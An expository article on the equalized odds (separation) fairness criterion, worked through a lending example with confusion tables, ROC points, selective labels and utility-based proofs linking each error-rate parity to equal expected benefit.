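# Equalized odds (separation): its two component parities, the utility weights under which it means equal benefit, and its conflict with calibration

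## Decisions, outcomes, groups and error rates

Equalized odds, also called separation, is a fairness criterion for decisions based on predictions, such as whom to lend to or whom to release on bail. It requires that people with the same actual outcome have the same chance of a positive decision, whichever group they belong to. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it under the name "equalized odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, as a requirement that two error rates match across groups.

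Equalized odds does not measure how good the decisions are overall. A lender who tossed a coin for every application would satisfy it, since heads is equally likely for every group. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the criterion is comparative because it depends on how one group fares relative to another. On a non-comparative account, an algorithm can be unfair simply because it is inaccurate.

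### The lending example

A lender approves or refuses each loan application. D is the decision, with D = 1 for approval and D = 0 for refusal. Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay a loan and Y = 0 for one who would default. A is the applicant's group, which is either group A or group B. Inside a formula, A always means the variable. The notation follows Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), whose *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* uses the same lending case.

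Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would repay and 500 would default. The lender approves 400 of those who would repay and 100 of those who would default.

| Group A | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (D = 1) | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Refused (D = 0) | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table, or confusion matrix. In the standard names for its four inner cells, "positive" and "negative" refer to the decision, and "true" and "false" to whether the decision fits the outcome. The 400 approved repayers are true positives and the 100 approved defaulters are false positives. The 100 refused repayers are false negatives and the 400 refused defaulters are true negatives.

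Every rate in the debate is one count from this table divided by another.

| Rate | Share of whom | In symbols | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | all applicants, who would repay | P(Y = 1) | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| Selection rate | all applicants, whom the lender approves | P(D = 1) | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | repayers, whom the lender approves | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1) | 400/500 = 80% |
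| False positive rate (FPR) | defaulters, whom the lender approves | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0) | 100/500 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | approved applicants, who would repay | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1) | 400/500 = 80% |
| False omission rate | refused applicants, who would repay | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 0) | 100/500 = 20% |

The upright bar means "given". P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1) is the probability of approval given that the applicant would repay.

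Authors differ on which outcome counts as positive. Here, as in the work of Baumann and colleagues, Y = 1 is repayment. In *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on risk claims that uses real loan data, Y = 1 is default. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, a positive is a prediction that someone will commit another crime, so a false positive is bad for the person who receives it. If the lender coded default and refusal as 1, a "false positive" would be a repayer who was refused, and the false positive rate would equal one minus the TPR in the table above. Equalized odds would still require the same thing, because it constrains both error rates. But the meaning of a claim about only one error rate depends on the coding, so the reader has to check which outcome the author coded as 1.

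### Conditioning on the outcome or on the decision

The TPR and the positive predictive value have the same numerator, the 400 approved repayers, but different denominators. The TPR divides by everyone who would repay (the column total), and the positive predictive value divides by everyone the lender approved (the row total). The TPR is a creditworthy applicant's chance of approval, while the positive predictive value is the repayment rate the lender sees in its loan book.

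In group A both come to 80%, and this is an accident of the example. The general relation is

TPR × p = positive predictive value × selection rate,

because each side equals the share of all applicants who are approved repayers, here 40%. The two rates agree only when the base rate equals the selection rate (or when there are no approved repayers at all). Group A has 500 repayers and 500 approvals, so they agree. The same accident makes the FPR and the false omission rate both 20%, even though the 100 people in one numerator are approved defaulters and the 100 in the other are refused repayers.

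The two directions are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait "out of the total number of people predicted to have the trait". That denominator is a row of the table, so the quantity is the false discovery rate, which is one minus the positive predictive value. In group A the error would go unnoticed, since both rates are 100 out of 500, or 20%. The distinction matters because equalized odds compares columns across groups, while equal false discovery rates across groups amount to predictive parity, a different criterion that competes with equalized odds.

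### Conditional independence

Two variables are independent when learning one tells you nothing about the other. Approval is independent of group if the selection rate is the same in every group. Conditional independence is the same idea applied after sorting people by a third variable. The decision is independent of the group given the outcome, written

D ⊥ A ∣ Y,

if P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = a) takes the same value for every group a, once y is fixed at 1 or at 0. Suppose someone tells you that an applicant would repay. You now have some estimate of the chance that the lender approved her. If conditional independence holds, being told her group as well gives you no reason to revise it.

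Equalized odds allows selection rates to differ between groups. A lender who satisfies it and approves repayers more often than defaulters will approve a larger share of a group with a higher repayment rate. The decision is therefore related to group across all applicants, but not among applicants with the same outcome. Hardt and colleagues say the decision may depend on the group, but only through the outcome.

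The order of the variables matters in these statements too. Y ⊥ A ∣ D, called sufficiency, compares people who received the same decision. It holds when approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group, and the rate at which refused applicants would have repaid is also the same in every group. Sufficiency corresponds to the rows of the table.

With two groups, checking either condition requires two confusion tables, or eight counts in all. The check doesn't use the applicants' incomes and job histories or the lender's formula. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion with this property oblivious. An outsider who has the counts can therefore run the check without seeing the model. The drawback is that two lenders with the same counts get the same result, even if they made their decisions in different ways.

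### Scores and thresholds

Most lenders first compute a score, S, for each applicant and then approve everyone above a cutoff, or threshold, t. The score ranks applicants or estimates their chance of repaying. FICO credit scores, which are widely used in the United States, are the standard example. Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, and report that lenders commonly use a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans.

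Suppose the lender in the example gives each applicant in group A one of four scores, and each score equals the share of the applicants who receive it who would repay.

| Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 10 | 190 |

A score of 0.70 is then accurate in that 210 of its 300 holders repay. A single holder's default does not make it less accurate. A threshold of 0.5 approves the top two rows and reproduces the confusion table above. Moving the threshold changes every rate except the base rate.

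| Threshold | Approved | TPR | FPR | Positive predictive value | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 38% | 2% | 95% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 800 | 98% | 62% | 61% | 5% |

The column and row rates no longer happen to agree. At the strict threshold, 95% of approved applicants repay, but only 38% of applicants who would repay get a loan. The false positive rate is 2% (10 of 500 defaulters), and the false discovery rate is 5% (10 of 200 approvals). At the lenient threshold, the false positive rate is the higher of the two, at 62% compared with a false discovery rate of 39%.

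Error rates are properties of a decision rule, which is a score combined with a threshold. One score gives many pairs of TPR and FPR, one for each threshold, so anyone making a fairness claim about "the score" needs to specify whether they mean the numbers themselves or the approvals based on them.

### Expected utility

Where should the threshold sit? The usual answer uses expected utility: list the possible results, give each a number for how good or bad it is, weight each number by its probability, and add up. Take a lender who gains g on a repaid loan and loses c on a default. A loan to someone who repays with probability s has an expected value of

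s × g − (1 − s) × c,

which is above zero when s is greater than c/(g + c). If a default costs exactly what a repaid loan earns, the threshold is 0.5. Hardt and colleagues model a lender for whom a bad loan is 82/18 times as costly as a missed good one, about four and a half times, and the threshold rises to 0.82. With the four scores above, that lender would approve only the top row.

This is the lender's utility. The fairness question concerns the applicant's, which can be quite different. Baumann and colleagues assign a weight w_dy to each combination of decision d and outcome y: w11 is the value, to the applicant, of receiving a loan and repaying it, w10 of receiving one and defaulting, w01 of a refusal to someone who would have repaid, and w00 of a refusal to someone who would have defaulted. The expected utility of a group is then

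E(U) = w11 × P(D = 1, Y = 1) + w10 × P(D = 1, Y = 0) + w01 × P(D = 0, Y = 1) + w00 × P(D = 0, Y = 0).

Each probability is one cell of the confusion table divided by the total. For illustration, suppose a repaid loan is worth 10 to the applicant, a default is worth −4 because of the debt and the damaged credit record, and both kinds of refusal are worth 0. Group A's expected utility is then 10 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.1 = 3.6, which is an average over applicants who each receive 10, −4 or 0.

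We can also calculate the average separately for repayers and defaulters. It is 10 × 0.8 = 8 for repayers and −4 × 0.2 = −0.8 for defaulters. Half the group repays and half defaults, so the overall average is again 3.6. Whether to compare groups by the overall average or by the two separate averages is a moral choice, and it can change the conclusion.

### When nobody knows Y

The lender needs a score because, on the day of the decision, it doesn't know which applicants belong in the confusion table's column for people who would repay. Y becomes known later, and often only for some people. A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the lender never learns whether she would have repaid it. Researchers call outcomes of this kind selective labels.

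The gap can be very large. The loan data in *Hidden Tails* come from LendingClub, an American online lender, and cover 390,644 applications from 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 44,723 were repaid and 8,644 ended in default. The other 337,277 applications were rejected, so they have no repayment outcome. The positive predictive value conditions on approval, so it can be computed from the issued loans alone, as 44,723 out of 53,367, or 84%. The TPR and FPR condition on the outcome, so they also depend on how many rejected applicants would have repaid. If none would have, the TPR is 100%. If all would have, it is 44,723 out of 382,000, or 12%. The counts alone allow any value in between. They also allow an FPR anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

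Leaving out the refused applicants does not help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap in TPR between two groups is always zero when measured on approved applicants alone. Every repayer in that sample was approved, so the TPR is 100% in both groups whatever the lender did. They instead fill in the missing outcomes with a second prediction model, but its mistakes then distort the measured gap.

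Valdrighi and colleagues also describe two ways to understand the missing outcome. It may exist but be hidden, as when a refused applicant has a fixed ability to repay that the lender never observes. Or it may exist only if the loan is made, in which case a refused applicant has no Y, and "would repay" describes a hypothetical that somebody has to model.

Even an observed Y depends on how the outcome is defined. In the FICO data, a person counts as in default after failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days, on at least one account, within the following 18 to 24 months. At the 620 cutoff, 18% of people default in this sense, while the chance of default on an individual new loan is about 2%. Changing the definition reclassifies some people, which changes the base rate and both error rates. Hardt and colleagues recommend scrutinizing the outcome variable before applying their criterion, since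 its measurement may itself be unreliable or biased.

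## How equalized odds is built from two parities

### One definition, two equations

Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as the conditional independence introduced above, D ⊥ A ∣ Y. When the decision and the outcome take only the values 0 and 1, this amounts to two equations. With a and b standing for the two groups, they are

P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = b),

P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = b).

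The equation for Y = 1 makes the true positive rates equal, which is equality of opportunity. The equation for Y = 0 makes the false positive rates equal, which is false positive rate parity.

Conditional independence also requires refusal rates to match across groups, among repayers and among defaulters. This follows from matching approval rates, since an applicant's chance of refusal is one minus their chance of approval. The approval-rate equations for repayers and defaulters are both needed because they cover separate sets of applicants.

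### Each group as a point

Each group can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis. Group A is at (20%, 80%). A lender who refuses everyone puts every group at the bottom left corner, (0%, 0%), and one who approves everyone puts every group at the top right, (100%, 100%). A lender who decides by tossing a coin approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which puts every group on the diagonal between those corners. Perfect prediction puts every group at the top left corner, (0%, 100%).

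On this graph, equality of opportunity means the groups' points are at the same height, and FPR parity means they have the same horizontal position. Equalized odds requires both, so the points coincide.

If the lender uses a score, moving the threshold moves the point. The three thresholds for group A in the earlier table give (2%, 38%), (20%, 80%) and (62%, 98%). The curve through all such points is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

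Group B also has 1,000 applicants, but only 200 of them would repay and 800 would default. The three cases below treat group B in different ways and leave the decisions for group A unchanged.

| Group B's point (FPR, TPR) | Repayers approved, of 200 | Defaulters approved, of 800 | Parity with group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10%, 80%) | 160 | 80 | Equality of opportunity only |
| (20%, 60%) | 120 | 160 | FPR parity only |
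| (20%, 80%) | 160 | 160 | Both, so equalized odds |

Suppose the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group A. If it approves 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group B, repayers have the same chance of a loan in either group, but a defaulter in group B has half the chance of a defaulter in group A. If it instead approves 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group B, defaulters have equal chances but repayers don't. So neither parity implies the other. When both of group B's rates match group A's, the lender approves 320 people in group B, or 32%, compared with 50% in group A, and only half of those 320 would repay.

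Although the two parities are logically independent, a lender with a single score can't adjust a group's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) separately. Lowering group B's threshold to raise its TPR will usually raise its FPR as well, because changing the threshold only moves the group along its ROC curve.

Equal overall accuracy is a different requirement from equalized odds. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two men and two women, where one man and one woman would repay. A lender who approves both men and refuses both women is right half the time for each sex, yet the TPR and the FPR are both 100% for men and 0% for women. The paper describes equalized odds as strictly stronger than equal accuracy, but this is true only when base rates are equal or the lender is as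 accurate on repayers as on defaulters. For example, a lender with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% in both groups satisfies equalized odds, but its decisions are correct for 80% of group A and 74% of group B. The difference arises because a larger share of group B defaults, and the lender misjudges defaulters more often than repayers.

### Why Hardt and colleagues proposed it

Hardt and colleagues wanted an alternative to demographic parity, the requirement that selection rates match across groups. One of their objections is that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ. Suppose a lender who knew exactly who would repay approved 500 of 1,000 applicants (50%) in group A and 200 of 1,000 (20%) in group B. To satisfy demographic parity, she would have to refuse some repayers in group A or approve some defaulters in group B. Her original decisions satisfy equalized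 odds, because both groups have a false positive rate of 0% and a true positive rate of 100%.

Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity lets a lender assess one group carefully and guess about the other. Suppose the lender uses her score for group A and tosses a coin for each applicant in group B. She approves about half of each group, so demographic parity holds. But group B's point is now (50%, 50%), so its repayers have a 50% chance of a loan, compared with 80% in group A. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without intent to discriminate, when a lender has little data about a group. Equalized odds rules out this arrangement, and so penalizes a model that is accurate only for the majority.

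The lender can comply by predicting better in group B or worse in group A. Hardt and colleagues expect the requirement to push lenders towards better predictions, because poor accuracy costs the lender money and the lender can invest in data to improve it. They infer this from lenders' incentives. In their credit study, they calculate what each criterion would cost a lender, but they don't observe how lenders respond.

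Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, proposed a closely related criterion at the same time and were more explicit about when to use it. It suits cases where the decision maker can find out whether past decisions were correct. If the recorded "outcomes" are really past human judgments, as they may be in recruiting, comparing error rates treats those judgments as the truth, so Zafar and colleagues think comparing selection rates is more appropriate.

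### Equality of opportunity as a relaxation

Hardt and colleagues offered equality of opportunity as a weaker criterion for cases where Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have an equal chance of getting the loan, but it does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

The weaker criterion also costs the lender less profit. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" calculates the share of maximum profit that remains under each rule, using the FICO scores and the lender with the 0.82 threshold.

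| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The graph shows why the two middle rows differ. Equality of opportunity only requires the lender to bring the groups to the same height, and every continuous ROC curve passes through every height. She can still benefit from the score's greater accuracy among white applicants by approving fewer white defaulters. Equalized odds requires a point that every group can reach, so she has to give up accuracy in the groups where the score works best. Hardt and colleagues report that this stricter rule makes lending more conservative, which makes it slightly harder for creditworthy applicants in every group to get a loan, even though the criterion is supposed to help them.

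### Relabelling the outcome swaps the halves

If the lender codes default and refusal as 1, the new FPR is one minus the old TPR, and the new TPR is one minus the old FPR. On the graph, a point at (x, y) moves to (1 − y, 1 − x), so its old height determines its new horizontal position.

When group B was at (10%, 80%), equality of opportunity held and FPR parity failed. The relabelling leaves group A at (20%, 80%) but moves group B to (20%, 90%), so FPR parity now holds and equality of opportunity fails, though the lender has not changed any decisions. The relabelling does not affect equalized odds, which requires both parities and so fails either way.

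Relabeling the outcome swaps the two parities. If the lender relabels only the decision, so that 1 means refusal while Y = 1 still means repayment, each rate becomes one minus its original value, and each equation still applies to the same people.

This matters when people apply a criterion from one field in another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studies COMPAS, where Y = 1 means that a defendant reoffends. Defendants who would not reoffend correspond to the lender's repayers, and they have Y = 0, so equal treatment for them means FPR parity. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) calls this condition "predictive equality": among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released, detention rates are the same for every race.

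A decision maker who enforces only one of the two parities can choose it by asking which error does more harm. Zafar and colleagues suggest equal false positive rates for pretrial decisions, because jailing an innocent person may be worse than letting a guilty one go. For loans they suggest equal false negative rates, so that the lender does not turn away a larger share of deserving applicants in one group than in another. In his *CS 294* lecture slides, Hardt (2017) recommends equal true positive rates when the positive outcome is desirable, which he treats as equivalent to saying that false negatives do the main harm.

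The two descriptions can conflict if "outcome" means Y. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a test for a severe disease, where Y = 1 means being ill. Nobody wants that outcome, but the main concern is still a missed diagnosis, so equal true positive rates are the natural choice. It is therefore better to base the choice on which error harms the person most, and this can vary even within one field. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A high-risk label is then a benefit, and the person harmed by an error is someone who would reoffend but is offered no help.

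So choosing only one of the two parities depends on a moral judgment about which people have a claim to equal treatment. Equalized odds avoids that choice by requiring both, which protects both sets of people but is a stricter constraint.

### Scores instead of decisions

The same definition applies to a score S, written S ⊥ A ∣ Y. Repayers must have the same distribution of scores in every group, and so must defaulters. If the lender applies one threshold to everyone, the decisions satisfy equalized odds, because the groups have the same true and false positive rates at every threshold.

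A single cutoff satisfies equalized odds only if it falls at the same point on both groups' ROC curves, and this can fail even when the curves have the same shape. Suppose a credit score satisfies separation, and someone then adds 50 points to every score in group A. Each group's curve stays the same, but a cutoff of 620 now falls at a different point on each. Hardt and colleagues call such curves matching but not identical. The groups' scores are misaligned, but the score still ranks people equally well in both groups, so the lender can restore equalized odds by setting group A's cutoff 50 points higher.

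*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a weaker pair of conditions. Balance for the positive class requires that people with Y = 1 have the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people with Y = 0. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the average score is the TPR for people with Y = 1 and the FPR for people with Y = 0, so the two conditions reduce to equalized odds.

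With more than two scores, equal averages can hide very different error rates. In group A, using the four scores from the lending example, repayers average 0.71 and defaulters average 0.29. Imagine that every repayer in group B scores exactly 0.71 and every defaulter exactly 0.29. Both balance conditions hold. Yet the error rates depend heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) |
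|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (20%, 80%) | (0%, 100%) |
| 0.9 | (2%, 38%) | (0%, 0%) |

All of group B's repayers get loans at a threshold of 0.5, and none do at 0.9. Separation of the score implies equal averages, but equal averages do not imply separation, or even equalized odds at a single threshold.

Chouldechova's criterion, error rate balance, requires equal false positive and false negative rates at a given cutoff, so a score can meet it at one cutoff and fail it at another. COMPAS failed it across the range of cutoffs. Critics had complained that ProPublica, which accused the tool of bias against Black defendants, set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, at 4 on a ten-point scale, but Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance at 7 as well.

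### More than two classes or groups

Many decisions have more than two possible results. A bank may sort applicants into prime, subprime and reject, and a hospital may sort patients into routine, urgent and emergency. Hardt and colleagues' definition already covers these cases. Grazioso and colleagues write it out as

P(D = k ∣ Y = j, A = a) = P(D = k ∣ Y = j, A = b)

for every decision k, every true class j and every pair of groups a and b.

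With K classes and two groups, equalized odds requires K(K − 1) separate equations, which is two when K = 2 and six when K = 3. Within each true class, the shares of people receiving each of the K possible decisions add up to one, so if K − 1 of them match across the groups, the last must match too. Each true class therefore contributes K − 1 equations. Each further group adds another K(K − 1).

With three classes, equalized odds does not split into the same two halves, because there is no single "positive" outcome to condition on. Grazioso and colleagues propose two other ways of dividing the requirement. Under diagonal equality, the system must correctly classify the same share of each true class in every group. Off-diagonal equality compares each kind of mistake separately.

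Diagonal equality can hold despite a serious disparity. Suppose the bank correctly classifies half of the true subprime applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, it wrongly rejects 15% of all true subprime applicants and upgrades 35% to prime. In the second, it wrongly rejects 45% and upgrades 5%. Its mistakes mostly favor applicants in the first group and mostly harm those in the second.

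Off-diagonal equality would detect this. Grazioso and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to equalized odds when it holds exactly. If every kind of mistake has the same rate in both groups, the total error rate is also the same, and so is the rate of correct decisions, which is one minus that total. They still classify it as a relaxation because exact equality is rare in practice and the measure isolates disparities in mistakes. With only two classes, diagonal equality is also equivalent to equalized odds, because it requires equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates.

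A common shortcut is to turn a problem with several classes into yes-or-no problems, each comparing one class with all the rest. Grazioso and colleagues tested this by training random forest classifiers on two datasets. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between groups in any cell of the table. On census records sorted into three classes by income and education, the gap between men and women was 0.33. When they merged classes, the measured gap was 0.09, 0.33 or 0.18, depending on which class they singled out, so running all three comparisons and taking the largest gap would have found the full 0.33. On student records, with groups defined by gender and international status, even the largest gap from the merged comparisons was too low. They gave 0.43, 0.45 and 0.40, while the full table gave 0.61. Some of that gap may be sampling noise, since splitting people by two attributes can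 leave small groups.

Splitting people by several attributes at once is still worthwhile, because checking one attribute at a time can hide a disparity. For example, with equal numbers of repayers in each group, the TPR could be 90% for white men and Black women but 70% for white women and Black men. The TPR would then be 80% for men, for women, and for each race. Grazioso and colleagues address this by treating every combination of attributes as its own group.

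### The names

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), Mitchell, Potash and colleagues complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in this field, and the terminology for equalized odds is more inconsistent than most. "Separation" is now the usual name for the general condition. For example, Xu's *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses it for both discrete and continuous variables and keeps "equalized odds" for yes-or-no classification. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) places equalized odds under "classification parity", a broad category that also includes equal predictive values.

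| Name | Source | What has to be equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Xu | The distribution of the prediction, given Y |
| Positive rate parity | Hardt | TPR and FPR |
| Error rate balance | Chouldechova | FPR and false negative rate, at a given threshold |
| Absence of disparate mistreatment | Zafar and colleagues | Whichever misclassification rates the auditor selects |
| Predictive equality | *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* | FPR only |
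| Balance for the positive and negative class | Kleinberg and colleagues | Average score, given Y |

"Disparate mistreatment" is the loosest of these terms. Zafar and colleagues call Hardt and colleagues' criterion equivalent to theirs, but Zafar's list of possible rates also includes the overall error rate, the false discovery rate and the false omission rate. The two criteria are the same only if the auditor selects both the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

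Some authors also apply the name "equal opportunity" to the wrong parity. Hardt and colleagues defined it as equal true positive rates, the equation for Y = 1. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that they used the name for equal false positive rates. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, write both equations correctly but give the name to the one for Y = 0. The confusion may come from criminal justice, where 1 marks the bad outcome and equal false positive rates play the moral role that equal true positive rates play when 1 marks the good outcome.

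## Each parity as equal expected utility

Equal true positive rates give repayers in both groups the same chance of a loan. Whether those repayers also benefit equally depends on how a loan or a refusal affects them. In a paper posted in 2022 and revised in 2023, Baumann and colleagues work out when equal chances and equal benefit are the same requirement. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reprints a later version of the paper with the same results, renumbered.

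### Four choices behind a fairness criterion

The framework builds a fairness criterion from four choices taken from theories of distributive justice, the branch of political philosophy about how to share benefits and burdens. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) put these choices as questions in a short workshop paper, *Unification, Extension, and Interpretation of Group Fairness Metrics for ML-Based Decision-Making*. What do the decisions distribute? Between whom do they distribute it? Which subgroups should we compare? What would a just distribution look like?

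The decisions distribute utility, meaning the benefit or harm a person gets from them. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in the philosophical companion paper *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, define utility as what people have objective reasons to desire. By this definition, a loan that will ruin an applicant harms her even if she is delighted to get it. Only gains and losses from the decision count, so her prior wealth is excluded.

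The relevant groups are the ones to compare, such as women and men. Hertweck and colleagues count a group as relevant only if membership plausibly causally influences the outcome or the prediction, directly or indirectly. Without that limit, an auditor could redraw the groups until their averages matched, or object to a difference that arose by coincidence. They call this a pragmatic solution and concede that counterexamples remain.

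The claim differentiator, J, is the feature that determines which people have equal moral claims to utility. It could be need, merit or responsibility, and the right one depends on the context. Luck egalitarians, for example, accept inequalities that come from people's choices but not from their circumstances, so their J is people's choices.

The pattern of justice is the rule for spreading utility across the groups once J has settled whom to compare. Every standard group criterion uses the egalitarian pattern, though the framework also allows others, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible. The egalitarian pattern requires

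E(U ∣ J = j, A = a) = E(U ∣ J = j, A = b).

The equation requires people with the same claim to have the same expected utility in each group. These are averages, so individuals with equal claims can still fare very differently. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, later argued that the equation is therefore not egalitarian justice itself, which would give every equally deserving individual the same utility. No real decision system achieves that, and they use equal group averages to test whether the departures from this ideal fall more heavily on one group. They imagine a class of students who all deserve a B, and a teacher who gives a C only to the few who belong to a small group. Grades vary little across the class, but the small group's lower average shows the bias.

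### The utility function in lending

For a single applicant, Baumann and colleagues combine the four utility weights introduced earlier as

U = w11·D·Y + w10·D·(1 − Y) + w01·(1 − D)·Y + w00·(1 − D)·(1 − Y).

D and Y are each 0 or 1, so for any one applicant three of the four products are zero and U equals the weight for her case. For someone who gets a loan and defaults, D = 1 and Y = 0, so U = w10.

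Hertweck and colleagues suggest values for lending, with a reason for each.

| Weight | Applicant | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| w11 | Approved, repays | +10 | She can use the loan as planned |
| w10 | Approved, defaults | −5 | She ends up in debt and will find it harder to borrow again |
| w01 | Refused, would have repaid | −1 | She loses time applying elsewhere, but another bank will probably approve her |
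| w00 | Refused, would have defaulted | 0 | She misses no opportunity, since she could not have repaid |

These numbers are illustrative. The paper proposes that, in practice, representatives of the applicants settle them together with experts. Adding the same constant to all four weights, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change whether two groups have equal expected utility. We could therefore set w00 to 0 and w11 to 1, which would make the other two weights −0.5 for a default and −0.1 for refusing someone who would have repaid.

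A loan changes an applicant's utility by the approved weight minus the refused weight for her outcome. For repayers this change is Δ1 = w11 − w01 = 10 − (−1) = 11. For defaulters it is Δ0 = w10 − w00 = −5 − 0 = −5.

### Equal true positive rates

Proposition 4.3 of Baumann and colleagues covers the case where J = Y and only people with Y = 1 are compared. Equal expected utility is then equivalent to equality of opportunity if w11 and w01 each have the same value in both groups and w11 ≠ w01.

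To prove it, set Y = 1 in the utility function. The two terms containing (1 − Y) disappear:

U = w11·D + w01·(1 − D).

Collect the terms in D:

U = w01 + (w11 − w01)·D = w01 + Δ1·D.

Now average over the repayers in group a. Since D is 0 or 1, its average is the share of them whom the lender approves, which is the TPR:

E(U ∣ Y = 1, A = a) = w01 + Δ1·TPR_a.

The egalitarian pattern sets this equal to the same expression for group b:

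w01 + Δ1·TPR_a = w01 + Δ1·TPR_b.

Subtract w01 from both sides:

Δ1·TPR_a = Δ1·TPR_b.

Divide by Δ1, which is not zero:

TPR_a = TPR_b.

Each step also works in reverse, so equal true positive rates imply equal expected utility and equal expected utility implies equal true positive rates.

Suppose the lender approves 80% of repayers in group A and 60% in group B. Repayers' average utility is then −1 + 11 × 0.8 = 7.8 in group A and −1 + 11 × 0.6 = 5.6 in group B. Counting gives the same result for group B. Of its 200 repayers, 120 get a loan worth 10 and 80 get a refusal worth −1, for a total of 1,120, or 5.6 each. If the lender raises group B's TPR to 80%, both groups average 7.8.

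Both conditions do real work in the proof. If a loan made no difference to repayers, Δ1 would be zero and their expected utility would be w01 at any TPR. The lender could approve every repayer in one group and none in the other, and expected utilities would still be equal. (When Baumann and colleagues explain how to recover the TPR itself as an expected utility, they print the weights as w11 = w01 = 1, and the thesis repeats this. It must be a slip for w11 = 1 and w01 = 0, since equal weights are exactly what the proposition rules out.)

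The other condition fails if the same decision has a different utility for different groups. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, point out that a refusal may harm a qualified applicant more if she comes from a disadvantaged group and has fewer alternatives. Suppose a refusal lowers a repayer's utility by 6 in group B and by 1 in group A. With a TPR of 80% in both groups, repayers have the same chance of approval, but their average utility is 7.8 in group A and 6.8 in group B.

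The equivalence holds for every possible lender only if the weights for repayers are the same in both groups. A lender who refuses all repayers has a TPR of zero in both groups and leaves each repayer with w01, so w01 has to match. A lender who approves all repayers has a TPR of one in both groups and leaves each with w11, so w11 has to match too. The weights for defaulters don't appear in the argument and can take any values.

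### Equal false positive rates

Proposition B.4 is the counterpart for people with Y = 0. It requires w10 and w00 to be the same for both groups and different from each other. Setting Y = 0 removes the terms containing Y and leaves

U = w10·D + w00·(1 − D) = w00 + Δ0·D.

The average of D among defaulters is the FPR, so

E(U ∣ Y = 0, A = a) = w00 + Δ0·FPR_a.

Setting the two groups equal gives

w00 + Δ0·FPR_a = w00 + Δ0·FPR_b.

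Subtracting w00 and dividing by Δ0 leaves FPR_a = FPR_b. This time the weights for repayers play no part.

If the lender approves 20% of defaulters in group A and 10% in group B, defaulters' average utility is −5 × 0.2 = −1 in group A and −5 × 0.1 = −0.5 in group B. Under these weights a loan harms a defaulter, so group B's defaulters are better off for being half as likely to get one.

So the sign of Δ0 determines which group is disadvantaged by a difference in false positive rates, and that sign is open to argument. Someone who defaults has still had the use of the money, and if that outweighed the debt, Δ0 would be positive and group B's defaulters would be worse off. FPR parity is equivalent to equal expected utility either way, since the proof only needs Δ0 to be nonzero.

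### From a gap in rates to a gap in utility

When a parity fails, the same formulas give the size of the failure in utility. Subtracting one group's expected utility from the other's cancels w01 or w00 and leaves

∣E(U ∣ Y = 1, A = a) − E(U ∣ Y = 1, A = b)∣ = ∣Δ1∣ × ∣TPR_a − TPR_b∣,

∣E(U ∣ Y = 0, A = a) − E(U ∣ Y = 0, A = b)∣ = ∣Δ0∣ × ∣FPR_a − FPR_b∣.

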